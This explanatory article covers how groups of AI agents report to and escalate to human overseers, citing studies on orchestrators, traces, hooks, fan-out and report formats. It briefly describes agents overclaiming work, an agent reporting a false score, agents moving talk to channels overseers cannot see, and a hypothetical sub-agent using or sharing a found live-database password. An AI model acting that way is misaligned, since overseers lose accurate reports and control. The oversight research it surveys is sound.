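# How groups of AI agents report and escalate to human overseers

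## What does it mean for AI agents to report to a human?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file. The program uses a tool to carry out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next action. A multi-agent system is several such agents that work on related tasks and can affect or message one another. The overseer is the human who is responsible for the agents' conduct and has the authority to correct or stop them. Agents report to a human when information about their work reaches that person, and any route the information takes is a reporting channel.

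Ordinary software needs less reporting, because a person can read the program before it runs. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts a process, which executes a program, with an agent, which pursues a goal. The agent decides what to do as it goes, based on the goal, what it observes and what it remembers, so nobody can inspect a finished plan beforehand. People can test the agent in advance and limit it with permissions, but they have to find out what it actually did from the agent, another agent or a record.

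### Orchestrators, sub-agents and traces

In many systems, an agent called an orchestrator splits a task among other agents, called sub-agents, which report back to it, and then combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system, which runs on the company's Claude models. A lead agent plans the research and starts three to five sub-agents in parallel. Each one searches, reads and sends back condensed findings, and the lead then writes the answer or orders another round. Anthropic approvingly likens the sub-agents to "intelligent filters", because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the lead would run out of room if it received everything its sub-agents read. Filtering, the loss or alteration of information as agents select and summarise it on its way up, is therefore partly the purpose of the arrangement.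 It is also a concern for the human overseer, who is responsible for the outcome but does not decide which details are left out.

Other systems have no agent at the top. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) compares the orchestrator's hub-and-spoke layout with swarms and looser networks. In a swarm, agents share one goal and exchange messages constantly. In a looser network, each agent keeps a standing job, such as finance or IT support. Much of the communication in these systems is lateral, between agents at the same level, and a human may never see it.

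The trace is the full record of an agent's messages, reasoning and actions, as distinct from the agent's own report of them. Users complained that the research agents were missing obvious information, but until Anthropic added full tracing, its engineers could not tell whether the agents had searched badly, picked poor sources or run into broken tools.

Traces get long quickly, though, and systems have grown. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for its programming tool Claude Code, gives a default ceiling of 20 sub-agents at once, and Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the same software describes a separate mechanism for runs of dozens to hundreds. Some runs in 2026 were far larger. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) lists about 60 sub-agents in an Anthropic run that improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, about 1,200 agents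 on the unauthorised message board behind July's attack on the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, and about ten thousand agents, over 88 hours, in the OpenAI run that produced a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The OpenAI run generated some 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, which would take one person about 760 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep.

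Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own swarms for a few weeks, and estimate that reviewing all the output would take them months. Foster treats oversight at this scale as a problem of allocating scarce human attention. Much then depends on what the overseer receives without asking and what they have to look for.

### Four routes to the overseer

Information reaches human overseers through routine reports, escalations, traces and bypass channels. The four differ in who starts the exchange and who can block it, and Claude Code has some version of each.

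A routine report is one that an agent initiates because its task has ended or a set time has come. In Claude Code, a sub-agent's tool calls and intermediate results stay with the sub-agent. Only its final message goes to the agent above, and Anthropic warns developers that this agent may summarise the message again in its own response. Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, three layers deep by default, so a fact from the bottom layer can pass through four write-ups before it reaches the screen, and any of the four agents can leave it out. A person can instruct the main agent to pass on a sub-agent's words verbatim, but has to think to do so. OpenClaw, another program with sub-agents, has the main agent rewrite their results for the user in its normal voice. The software that runs the agents in Claude Code also scans each report for text that imitates system commands. It may insert a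 backslash or a warning line, but it never removes or rewords anything.

An escalation passes a decision or a problem to a higher level, ending with a human. The agent may start it because it judges that it should ask, or the software may start it because a rule requires approval for a certain action. Claude Code relies mainly on such rules. An ordinary sub-agent there has no tool for asking the user a question, although a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation so far, does. When a background sub-agent attempts an action that needs approval, a permission prompt with the sub-agent's name appears in the user's main session. A message from another agent doesn't count as approval, so the orchestrator cannot answer for the user.

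But the person's own settings can block the prompt. Anthropic lists one mode that refuses calls that would have raised a prompt, another that skips nearly all prompts, and a third that leaves the review to an automated classifier. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which agents work as a team under a lead. A teammate that has to plan before it acts sends the lead a request for approval, but the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

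Humans have to look up traces themselves. Claude Code writes each sub-agent's transcript to a separate file, so a human can check what happened even if no agent mentions it. But the transcript may have been deleted, or the human may lack access, lack time or not know which file to open. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. When a sub-agent finishes successfully, its row disappears from the panel at once, and a hint about where to find it normally stays for 30 seconds. Agents can read traces too, though sometimes only in an edited copy. OpenClaw gives its main agent a tool for reading a sub-agent's history that removes anything resembling a password and cuts blocks of text at 4,000 characters.

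A bypass channel is a route to an overseer that does not pass through the agent's orchestrator or teammates. An agent can start the exchange if someone has given it a way to do so, such as a tool that alerts a security team. The overseer can also start it. In a Claude Code team, for example, the person can open any teammate's transcript and write to that teammate without going through the lead. Software can start it too, through a hook, which is a small script that runs automatically at set moments, such as before or after a tool call. Hooks in the session's settings also run for sub-agents.

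Anthropic's example of a hook is a script that checks every command a database agent wants to run and blocks any that would change the data. As written, the script sends its message only to the agent, so an engineer who wanted it to report to a person would have to add a line that notifies one. The hook's output does not pass through the orchestrator, so the orchestrator cannot filter it, but whoever maintains the settings can switch the hook off or break it by accident. On macOS and Linux, the script fails and blocks nothing if nobody marks it as executable.

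These routes overlap somewhat. A permission prompt, for example, is both an escalation, because it asks for a decision, and a bypass, because it skips the orchestrator.

### Five ways a channel fails

1. The agent sends nothing, because it does not treat the fact as worth reporting or has no means of sending it.
2. The report comes late, after the moment when the overseer could have prevented the harm.
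3. Agents on the way up filter the report, and drop or alter the part that mattered.
4. The report is false, whether through an honest error or through overclaiming, which is reporting more work, or more certainty, than the agent's own trace supports.
5. Nobody reads the report, or the person who reads it lacks the authority or the means to act.

A report can be false without any bad intent. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical factory whose forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a chart as 105 thousand. The purchasing agent accepts the number without checking it and places rush orders for materials to match, and each message looks like a normal report.

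### Twenty-four agents and a password

Suppose a company sets 24 coding agents to work on the software behind its online shop. Three orchestrators direct eight sub-agents each, and one engineer is responsible for all of them. One sub-agent is fixing a test that keeps failing. It opens a configuration file to see how the test connects to a practice database, but finds a password for the live customer database.

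The engineer needs to know that the password is in a file that agents can read, and whether this agent used it. The password is a security problem even if the agent never used it. Having the password also does not give the agent the right to use it. Foster separates capability from authority, and one of his examples is an agent that can delete a database but is not authorised to.

If the system works like Claude Code, with each orchestrator as the main agent in a session the engineer has open, there are several points where the news can be passed on or go no further.

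1. The sub-agent reads the file. It already has permission to read files, so no prompt appears. The trace now contains the password, and nobody is looking at the trace.

2. The sub-agent may try the password. If the connection needs approval, a prompt reaches the engineer before anything happens, and this is probably the best chance of catching it. But perhaps the engineer answered another sub-agent's prompt that morning by allowing such commands for the rest of the session. Claude Code applies an answer of that kind to the whole session, so the connection goes through without a new prompt. In the mode that refuses automatically, the connection fails and the engineer again sees no prompt.

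3. The sub-agent may tell another agent. Claude Code lets sub-agents with the messaging tool write to named agents in the same session, and one that is struggling with a similar test might receive the password as a helpful tip. Two agents then hold it, and the engineer still knows nothing.

4. The sub-agent writes its final report. What goes in depends heavily on what the orchestrator asked for. One of Anthropic's sample instructions has a sub-agent run the tests and "report only the failing tests with their error messages". A sub-agent that followed such an instruction to the letter would leave the password out, and it would have done nothing dishonest.

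5. The orchestrator combines eight reports. If the sub-agent did mention the password, the mention is a line or two among eight accounts of code repairs, and the orchestrator may drop it as irrelevant to whether the tests pass. It may also hold it up. The lead agents in Anthropic's 2025 research system waited for a whole set of sub-agents to finish before they went on, and under that arrangement one slow repair would delay the warning. Claude Code's sub-agents now run in the background by default, which removes that particular wait.

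6. The engineer receives three summaries, and may read them at once, skim them for failed tests, or leave them until the evening. An engineer who does spot the line may have no right to change the password of the customer database, and must then find the person who has.

If the warning stops anywhere along this path, the facts remain in the trace for 30 days, but in one of 24 transcripts that the engineer has no particular reason to open. A hook script that ran after each file read and looked for text resembling a password could have alerted the engineer before the sub-agent did anything else, if somebody had thought to check for passwords when setting up the system.

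## How should the chain of command among agents be arranged?

In the online shop example, three orchestrators reported to the engineer, and the warning about the password had to go through one of them. The company could instead have put all the agents under a single orchestrator, added a layer of managers, let every agent message every other, or given them a board where they all post. Each choice affects how well the agents work together, what information reaches the engineer, and which single failure can stop it from getting there.

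### Four arrangements

With nine agents and one human, the simplest arrangement is to make one agent the orchestrator and the other eight its sub-agents. The human normally sees one answer, which the orchestrator wrote. The sub-agents coordinate through the orchestrator, so if one learns something another needs, the orchestrator has to notice and pass it on. If the orchestrator crashes, misreads a report or leaves something out, the human can lose touch with all eight sub-agents at once, unless there is a channel that bypasses the orchestrator.

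The human may not learn how the orchestrator divided the work. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "pseudo-orchestration", in which a nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and leaves no breakdown of the task that anyone could check. In the paper's own system, an open-source program for personal agents, a language model first lists the tasks and the dependencies between them, and an ordinary scheduler then runs them in that order. A human who opens the task list can see which task failed and which others were waiting for it.

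A tree puts leads between the top agent and the specialists. With nine agents, the top agent might direct two leads, each with three specialists. If a lead fails, the human is cut off from three specialists rather than eight. The top agent can still cut the human off from everyone, and a specialist's report has to pass through two agents instead of one to reach the human. Specialists with the same lead coordinate through that lead. Messages between specialists with different leads have to go up one branch and down the other, unless the designers add a direct link.

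In a fully connected group, every agent can message every other. *Agents that Matter* (2026), a study of how to attribute a group's results to its members, uses a version in which agents work in parallel and share their findings with all the others between rounds. No agent can block a message between two others, but this doesn't solve the problem of reporting to the human. If the designers name one agent as spokesperson, that agent becomes a single point of failure, like an orchestrator. If all nine agents write to the human, the human has nine reports to reconcile. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that dense connections speed up both coordination and the spread of errors, while sparse ones contain errors but make it harder for the group to correct them. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments.

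A shared message board lets each agent communicate with the others without a separate link to each one. A human with access can read what the agents told one another before any of them summarised it. No agent can cut the human off from the board, but a wrong access setting can, and there may be too many posts for the human to follow. The agents can also move a conversation to direct messages or to a board that the human does not know about, as in July's attack on Hugging Face.

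Real systems mix these arrangements. *Agents that Matter* also tests a hybrid, in which an orchestrator exchanges messages with every worker and the workers message one another. It has the same links as a fully connected group, but one agent assigns the work and writes the answer. Published research leans towards arrangements with an agent in charge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classes 18 of the 84 papers and systems it covers as centralised, 13 as hierarchical and only 4 as swarms. Zhang chose the collection by hand, so the counts do not show how common each form is in practice.

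### What coordination costs

Every message takes time from an agent's work. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that a company trained to work as small organisations, gives a simple model of this lost time. Suppose there are n agents, and each channel between two of them takes up a fraction c of an agent's time.

In a fully connected group, each agent has a channel to each of the n − 1 others, so the share of its time that goes on coordination is

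c(n − 1)

A tree needs only n − 1 channels for the whole group. Each channel has two ends and occupies an agent at each end, so n agents share 2(n − 1) ends between them. The average agent's share is

2c(n − 1)/n

If each link takes 12% of an agent's time (c = 0.12) and there are nine agents (n = 9), agents in the fully connected group spend 0.12 × 8 = 96% of their time on coordination. Agents in the tree spend an average of 2 × 0.12 × 8/9, or about 21%. Adding a tenth agent would raise the fully connected group's figure to 108%, which is impossible, while the tree's average stays below 24% however many agents join.

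But 21% is an average, and Zarov and colleagues warn that a hub can still be overloaded. A single orchestrator with eight sub-agents is also a tree, though a flat one, and the orchestrator has eight channels to sub-agents while each sub-agent has only one channel.

| Nine agents, c = 0.12 | Channels | Average agent's time | Busiest agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator, eight sub-agents | 8 | 21% | 96% (the orchestrator) |
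| Top agent, two leads, six specialists | 8 | 21% | 48% (each lead) |
| Fully connected | 36 | 96% | 96% (every agent) |

The lone orchestrator has almost no time left to check what it receives. Adding two leads reduces the top agent's share to 24%. This is the main argument for a middle layer, but it also puts one more agent between the human and the work.

The model assumes that every channel takes the same amount of time, but real channels vary widely. A sub-agent that reports once at the end takes little of the orchestrator's time. Zhang says that the Chinese company Moonshot reported up to 100 sub-agents for its Kimi K2.5 model and 300 for K2.6. An orchestrator with 300 sub-agents can give each, on average, at most a third of one per cent of its time, which is probably too little to supervise them closely. The model also has no term for a message board, where a post might take up reading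 time for eight agents or for none.

Zarov and colleagues measured the share of their agents' working time, excluding idle time, that went on coordination, such as messaging, hiring and reading other agents' posts. Across 21 kinds of long task in software building and simulated betting and trading, coordination took 12% of working time in teams with one specialist, 27% in teams with up to four and 30% in teams with up to eight.

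Coordination overhead grew much more slowly than the fully connected formula predicts, although it ended up higher than the tree formula gives for c = 0.12. A tree with c at about 0.16 fitted the data fairly well, while the best fully connected curve fitted worse than a flat line. The result is less firm than it looks, because it depends on counting use of the team's shared archive as coordination, and because the agents chose their own team sizes, so harder tasks may have led to both bigger teams and more talk.

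The extra coordination in large teams came from specialists talking to one another. In teams with room for five to eight specialists, the specialists spent 4.7% of their time talking to one another early in training and about 12% by the end. They spent only 1% to 3% of their time talking to the agent in charge, whatever the size of the team. A human who reads only that agent's messages therefore doesn't directly see most of the conversation.

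Designers probably shouldn't cut the lateral talk altogether. On the same tasks, teams that hardly coordinated scored below average, and so did teams that spent more than 40% of their time coordinating. Small teams did best at 5% to 15%, and large ones at 15% to 20%. These differences were small, and because the researchers did not set the amount of talk, they can't say that it caused the scores.

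### How the Avalon-M1 teams grew a middle layer

In each Avalon-M1 team, a "CEO" agent receives the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists. It gives each one a job title, a description and a set of tools, and it can fire them. All of the agents run on the same trained weights, known as a shared policy, so a "Data Engineer" and a "Quantitative Analyst" differ only in the text they receive.

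The agents share files, an archive for longer documents and a message board with topic channels. Each agent chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as short previews or not at all. Messages arrive only between an agent's turns. Any agent can also read any other agent's full trace. A specialist can send the CEO a structured report with a status, a summary and attached work, but none of the organisation's own tools is for writing to a human.

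Zarov and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that succeeds at tasks more likely. They added up each team's rewards and gave every agent in the team the same credit, so within one attempt, a specialist that found the crucial bug got as much credit as one that posted idle chatter. Training compared 16 attempts at a time, and useful habits could be reinforced only because teams that had them tended to score better. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, made it worthwhile to work in parallel.

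Over 200 training steps, the share of lead engineers among the agents that the CEO hired for software-building tasks rose from about 1% in the first 80 steps to 11% by the end. In early teams, every specialist typically reported to the CEO, while later teams often had a lead who built the core of the program and other agents who extended, tested or reviewed it. The share of opening plans that split the program into components fell from 71% to 36%, and the share that set out a sequence of building, testing and review rose from 22% to 49%.

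These leads did little conventional managing. They made twice as many production tool calls as the other specialists, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Other agents followed what the lead was building and sent the lead their work.

The share of team attempts with at least one peer review (a message that assesses a colleague's work and gives a verdict) also rose, from 40% to 67%. Some reviews caught serious errors. In one task, an agent designed an optical component and reported a score of 0.168. A verifier recalculated all 30 test cases, found that the design failed every optical requirement, and told the CEO that the real score was 0.0015. In a betting task, an analyst independently tested a colleague's model and found that it lost money, and the CEO told the agent placing the bets to stop. Other reviews were wrong, including one that called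 a chemist agent's accurate reading of a molecule an error.

These findings may not generalise widely. The researchers imposed a CEO from the start and penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the agents were never free to do without a boss or work alone. The model, at 120 billion parameters, is also well below the frontier. Still, a hierarchy can appear without this training. Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, in which a hundred agents with only messaging tools settled into two tiers on a formal mathematics task, with about a dozen acting as sub-leads. The same model's team stayed flat when building a knowledge base. Designers therefore can't assume that agents will follow the chain of command designed for them.

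A group of agents may not need a chain of command at all. Across 12 benchmarks, the eight-specialist teams scored about the same on average as eight agents that each worked alone, with another copy of the model picking the best of their answers. The teams finished in a little over half the time. Where speed matters less, eight separate attempts give the human eight traces to compare, with no messages between agents to follow.

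### When the human hears only from the hub

A hub is an agent through which most of the other agents' information passes. Avalon-M1's software teams often had two in sequence, a lead and then the CEO. The CEO read the lead's trace 25 times as often as other specialists' traces, and looked at those specialists 89% less than in teams without a lead. Leads took in about five times as much text from colleagues as they passed up to the CEO.

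If the agent that found the customer database password were a specialist in such a team and its lead didn't pass this on, the CEO could write an honest summary for the human without knowing about the password.

One lead's report on a chess program shows what a hub tends to pass on. The lead reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests had passed, sorted the failures into three groups and named the colleague responsible for each. This is a very good progress report on the code, but an overseer could not learn from it whether any agent had exceeded its permissions.

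Hubs do have an advantage, because they can catch mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four group arrangements across 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. Groups of independent agents amplified errors in the trace by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups with a central coordinator. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the coordinator checking results before combining them.

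*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of the effect. Each of n agents independently makes an error with probability p, and the final result is wrong if any error survives. The chance of a wrong result is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. A hub that detects a fraction d of the errors cuts each agent's chance of passing on an error to p(1 − d).

If nine agents each have a 5% error rate and nobody checks their work, the result is wrong 37% of the time, 7.4 times the rate for one agent. If a hub catches half the errors, this falls to 20%, about four times the rate for one agent. In this model the factor cannot exceed the number of agents, so a factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents. However, Kim and colleagues count errors in the trace, so their factor may not equal the increase in wrong final answers.

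*From Spark to Fire* (2026), which tracked errors as they spread through groups of agents, is less encouraging about hubs. Errors quickly saturated groups that had a hub or dense connections, and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. The two findings are compatible because a hub can stop a sub-agent's mistake if it checks incoming reports, but can repeat the mistake to everyone, including the human, if it accepts it.

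A hub is also bad at catching mistakes that it would make itself. Bisconti and colleagues point out that supervising agents can share the biases of the agents they watch. This risk is especially clear in a team like Avalon-M1's, where the CEO and the specialists have the same weights. Bisconti and colleagues recommend using different kinds of oversight signal, observing the agents through more than one path, and giving different supervisors separate authority. For the human, this means keeping the hub to combine and check work, but also having at least one source of information that the hub does not write. The human might, for example, read the board directly or receive the verifier's verdict along with the CEO's summary.

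Kim and colleagues also found that the best arrangement depends heavily on the task. Central coordination improved performance by 81% on financial analysis that divides neatly into parts. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Using a single agent for those tasks also leaves the overseer only one trace to read.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

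Researchers who study people supervising robots have a formula for fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise without neglecting any. It uses neglect time, which is how long an agent can work usefully without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person spends on an agent each time it needs attention.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Say a coding agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the person's time. The fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. The person spends 5 minutes on each agent in turn and returns to the first after 25 minutes, just as it needs attention again. The "+ 1" is the agent the person is attending to while the other four work.

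This schedule leaves the person no spare time. If they need 2 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, every visit takes 7 minutes and the fan-out drops to 3.9, which in practice means three agents. Agents also don't ask for help at regular intervals. If the 20 and 5 minutes are averages and the actual times vary randomly, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 6 minutes per request with five agents and about 2 minutes with three. Unless something sorts the requests by urgency, an agent that has found a live password waits in the same queue as one with a question about formatting.

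An engineer who can handle five agents may not be able to handle five orchestrators with eight sub-agents each. One problem is that an orchestrator's report on eight agents takes longer to check than one agent's report on itself. If interaction time rises from 5 minutes to 15, the fan-out falls from 5 to 2.3. The engineer could skim the reports to keep the time down, but would then be neglecting most of the 40 sub-agents, which is what fan-out is meant to rule out.

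*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the queue for a person who is available only occasionally and can answer at most one question per period. In its example, two coding agents need the same person at once, and one of them is asking which time zone defines a business day for a sales report. A question that an agent could have settled itself may hold up one that only the human can answer. In the model, an agent with more independent work may also ask sooner, because it can carry on while it waits, and this increases the demand on the human. The fan-out formula omits this effect, so in it more independent work only makes the human's job easier.

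People who already work this way seem to stay near the low end of these numbers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at their own research organisation who run several coding agents at once. Most ran two to four sessions, most commonly three. Each developer's maximum was usually between three and eight, although one described handing small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, lost track of which session was doing what, and struggled to resume work after interruptions. One developer with five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

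Even a single agent writes faster than a person can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5. The person therefore has to rely on summaries and signals, and better ones help. They built a tool that plans the work, logs each agent's actions and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention, then had 16 developers do short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at peak. They also reported that keeping track took less effort and that they switched contexts less.

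But the developers did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents when they stepped in. The dashboard showed which agent needed their attention, but they still had to understand the code well enough to judge it. Long and colleagues suggest that such tools should let people move quickly from the overview to the underlying evidence.

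## What should a report contain, and who needs which part?

A report is useful when it helps its reader decide what to do, and different readers have different decisions to make about the same event. In the online shop example, the engineer must decide whether to change the database password, while a fellow sub-agent only has to decide whether to run its next test. Sending both of them the engineer's report would make the sub-agent read about permissions and access logs that it can do nothing about, while sending both the sub-agent's report would leave the engineer to guess at most of what happened.

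Some readers also shouldn't have all the information. If the sub-agent pastes the customer database password into a report that goes to everyone, anyone who reads it can open the database.

### What five readers need

Other sub-agents need to know whatever changes their next step, such as which files they shouldn't touch or which jobs are already done. They rarely need to know how the reporting agent found out.

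The orchestrator needs a report that shows whether the sub-agent completed the task or just stopped, what is still open, and which other tasks any problems affect. It uses this information to decide whether the work is finished and what to assign next.

A checking agent decides whether to accept a claim, so it needs the claim, the original task and the evidence itself, not just the worker's description of the evidence. A checker that received only the sentence "all tests pass" could not confirm that the tests had passed.

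The engineer on duty has to decide whether to step in, so they need to know what happened, whether it is still going on, how much harm it could do and what they can do about it. They also need to know what the agents couldn't find out, because the engineer may be the only one with access to a log that has the answer.

The person accountable for the deployment, perhaps the company's head of technology, must decide whether the agents should have this job and these permissions at all. A report on one run is weak evidence for that decision, because the same agents can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. In *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked with five developers of multi-agent systems, who wanted to compare the outcomes of repeated runs before they looked at any single log. Someone who sets the agents' permissions probably needs the same comparison, along with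 the number of incidents and their consequences.

### Can models tell who needs what?

In many multi-agent systems, a language model decides what to tell each agent. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. The test covers instructions that an orchestrator writes for sub-agents, but reporting upwards takes a similar judgement about what information the reader lacks.

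Each of the 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six roles and gives the model 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. The model has to give each role exactly the pieces that role needs. In one version of the task it lists the pieces for each role, and in the other it writes the instructions. Every scenario includes a decoy, such as advice on naming the tags in a prompt, which might help the model write but is no use to any sub-agent.

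In one scenario, a dispatcher runs a team that solves mathematical problems. The team has a theorist and a coder, each with a reviewer. All four need a rule to end each turn with a brief report on the work done, the difficulties and any open questions. The dispatcher doesn't need this rule because it receives the reports and doesn't write them.

Sun and colleagues tested 33 commercial models from ten companies. A model passed a scenario only if every role got everything it needed and nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 62.0%. The average was 17.2%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35.7%.

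The rule is strict, so a model can make many correct decisions and still have a low pass rate. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 listed the pieces for each role, it included 95% of the pieces the roles needed, and 94% of what it included belonged there. It still passed only 17.7% of the scenarios in that version. Small error rates add up over the many decisions in a scenario, as they do across a group of agents.

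The models gave roles pieces they shouldn't have had and left out pieces they needed. In the listing version, the first error occurred an average of 2.18 times per scenario. Sun and colleagues report this as a leakage rate of 217.9%, but it is a count of leaks, not a proportion. The weakest models push the average up. Among the best models from each company, leaks per scenario ranged from 0.25 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.68, with GPT-5.5 at 0.49. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also left out 36% of the pieces that the roles needed.

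Omissions affected reviewers most. Several roles usually need the same background about the project. Across 27 of the models, 12% to 39% of worker roles didn't get it, depending on how the team was arranged, compared with 17% to 45% of reviewer roles. Reviewers missed out more often than workers in nine of the ten arrangements. A reviewer without the background can check that the work is tidy but may not notice that it solves the wrong problem.

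Some leaks do more than distract a sub-agent. A coder that receives the private tests meant for a reviewer can write code that passes them without solving the problem. Models also mixed up which agents owned which file, and sent the rules for the plan to agents that were writing the solution. Sometimes they put the instruction to read a file inside that file, where an agent would see it only after opening the file.

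Another error was to forbid something the sub-agent would never have thought of doing. In the shop, if all 24 agents received a message not to use the password in a certain file, most of them would learn from it where to find a password.

Planning first did not solve the problem, at least for small models. Sun and colleagues had three such models write a hidden list of what each role needed, and why, before writing the instructions, but none passed more often.

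The test has limits. The researchers wrote the answer key and did not check whether outsiders would agree with it. They also didn't run the sub-agents to see whether bad instructions led to bad work. The models were given all the pieces, whereas an agent that writes a report first has to notice that something is worth reporting. Even so, the error rates are high enough that designers probably shouldn't leave the choice entirely to a model. Ordinary software can remove passwords from a report and hold the report until certain fields are filled in.

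### Reports that a reader can check

Someone who did not watch the work needs a way to tell a well-supported claim from a guess. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HTN-Orchestrate*, try to provide one through the forms that their agents fill in. In their research system, a planner splits a question into sub-tasks, and each sub-task has an orchestrator that sends out researchers and verifiers. A researcher's report has six parts:

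- the scope, or what the agent investigated
- the finding, which may be a ranked list of candidates
- a ledger that marks each condition in the task as supported, contradicted or unresolved
- the evidence, such as a web address or a calculation
- the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1
- any conflicts between sources

The ledger is probably the most useful part, because it requires the agent to list what it could not confirm. If the sub-agent in the shop reported that nobody had used the password, it would have to mark the claim as unresolved, since it has no evidence about the other 23 agents.

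A verifier then checks the proposed answer independently. It gives a verdict of "confirmed", "needs correction" or "incomplete", and lists any claims that are wrong or that it couldn't confirm.

The system also records whether a task has ended separately from whether it has produced an answer. If an orchestrator runs out of leads, its task counts as completed so that later tasks can start with whatever it found, but the outcome field is set to "exhausted_unresolved". If the orchestrator wrote only "done", a reader couldn't tell that the task had ended without an answer.

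A form can't guarantee a true report, because an agent can write "supported" next to a false claim. It is also unclear how much the forms contributed to Deng and colleagues' results. Their system answered 89.7% of the questions in a difficult web-research test, compared with 87.3% for a simpler team of agents that used the same model. They removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, but they did not remove the report format.

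Another approach is to attach the trace, a full record of what the agents did, to the answer. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a system for the control rooms of open-pit mines, which the mining company Eramet is testing at one of its sites. A dispatcher might ask why performance dropped last week. The orchestrator asks one agent about the equipment and another about the haulage cycles, then answers with a link to the trace. If the answer attributes the drop to a mechanical breakdown, the dispatcher can check whether that came from the downtime data or was a guess.

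Guerin and colleagues give figures for only four queries and report no controlled evaluation, so it is unclear whether dispatchers open the links or catch errors that way. A link shows that a step took place, but not that the conclusion follows from it. Linking to the exact step also helps, because a reader sent to the whole trace still has to search it.

Layered summaries can make that search easier. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows a trace at three levels. The top level lists the agents' plans, the actions in each plan, and whether each action succeeded, failed or never started. The reader can open an action to see its operations with a short account of each result, and open an operation to read the raw log. Some of the information in the upper levels comes from the agents, which the researchers prompted to assess their own progress.

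Sheng and colleagues tested the tool with 12 developers, giving each two failed runs from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with one orchestrator and four other agents. The developers had 20 minutes per run to find out what went wrong, using the layered tool for one run and only the log in time order for the other. They found an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 with the log, and rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 5 with the tool and 3.4 with the log.

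Developers also agreed with one another more when they used the layers than when they used the log. Three developers examined each run under each condition. With the layers, 58% of the reported failures were spotted by all three, compared with 20% with the log. The layers helped most with bad plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see in a long list of messages.

The study was small and had no answer key, so some of the extra failures may not have been real. One participant's experience also shows why the raw log must remain available. The agents had recorded progress on a new plan, although they had only found the same article as before and had still not extracted the information. When she opened the details, she found that the agents did not seem to have considered all the earlier results in judging their progress, which she would have missed if she had relied on their assessment.

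The developers also knew from the start that each run had failed. An engineer with 24 agents at work doesn't know whether any of them has failed, so the top layer of a live report has to make unusual events stand out even when every task appears to be going well.

### What hospitals have learned about handovers

Hospitals have tested structured reports far more thoroughly than AI developers have. Doctors use one such format, I-PASS, when they hand over patients to a colleague at the end of a shift. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the colleague repeats the main points back.

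*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) measured errors on children's wards at nine hospitals for six months before and six months after they introduced the I-PASS handover program. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals were treating easier cases.

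AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, calls I-PASS the gold standard for clinical handovers. But the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the format itself, because it had no separate comparison group and the hospitals changed several things at once. The doctors also attended a workshop and practised in simulations, senior staff watched them and gave feedback, and posters promoted the programme.

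Later results are mostly encouraging. Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you* describes a study in 32 hospitals that were more varied and received less support, where adverse events fell by almost half. In orthopaedic surgery, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that eight of nine elements of the handover were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and urinary tract infections did not differ significantly.

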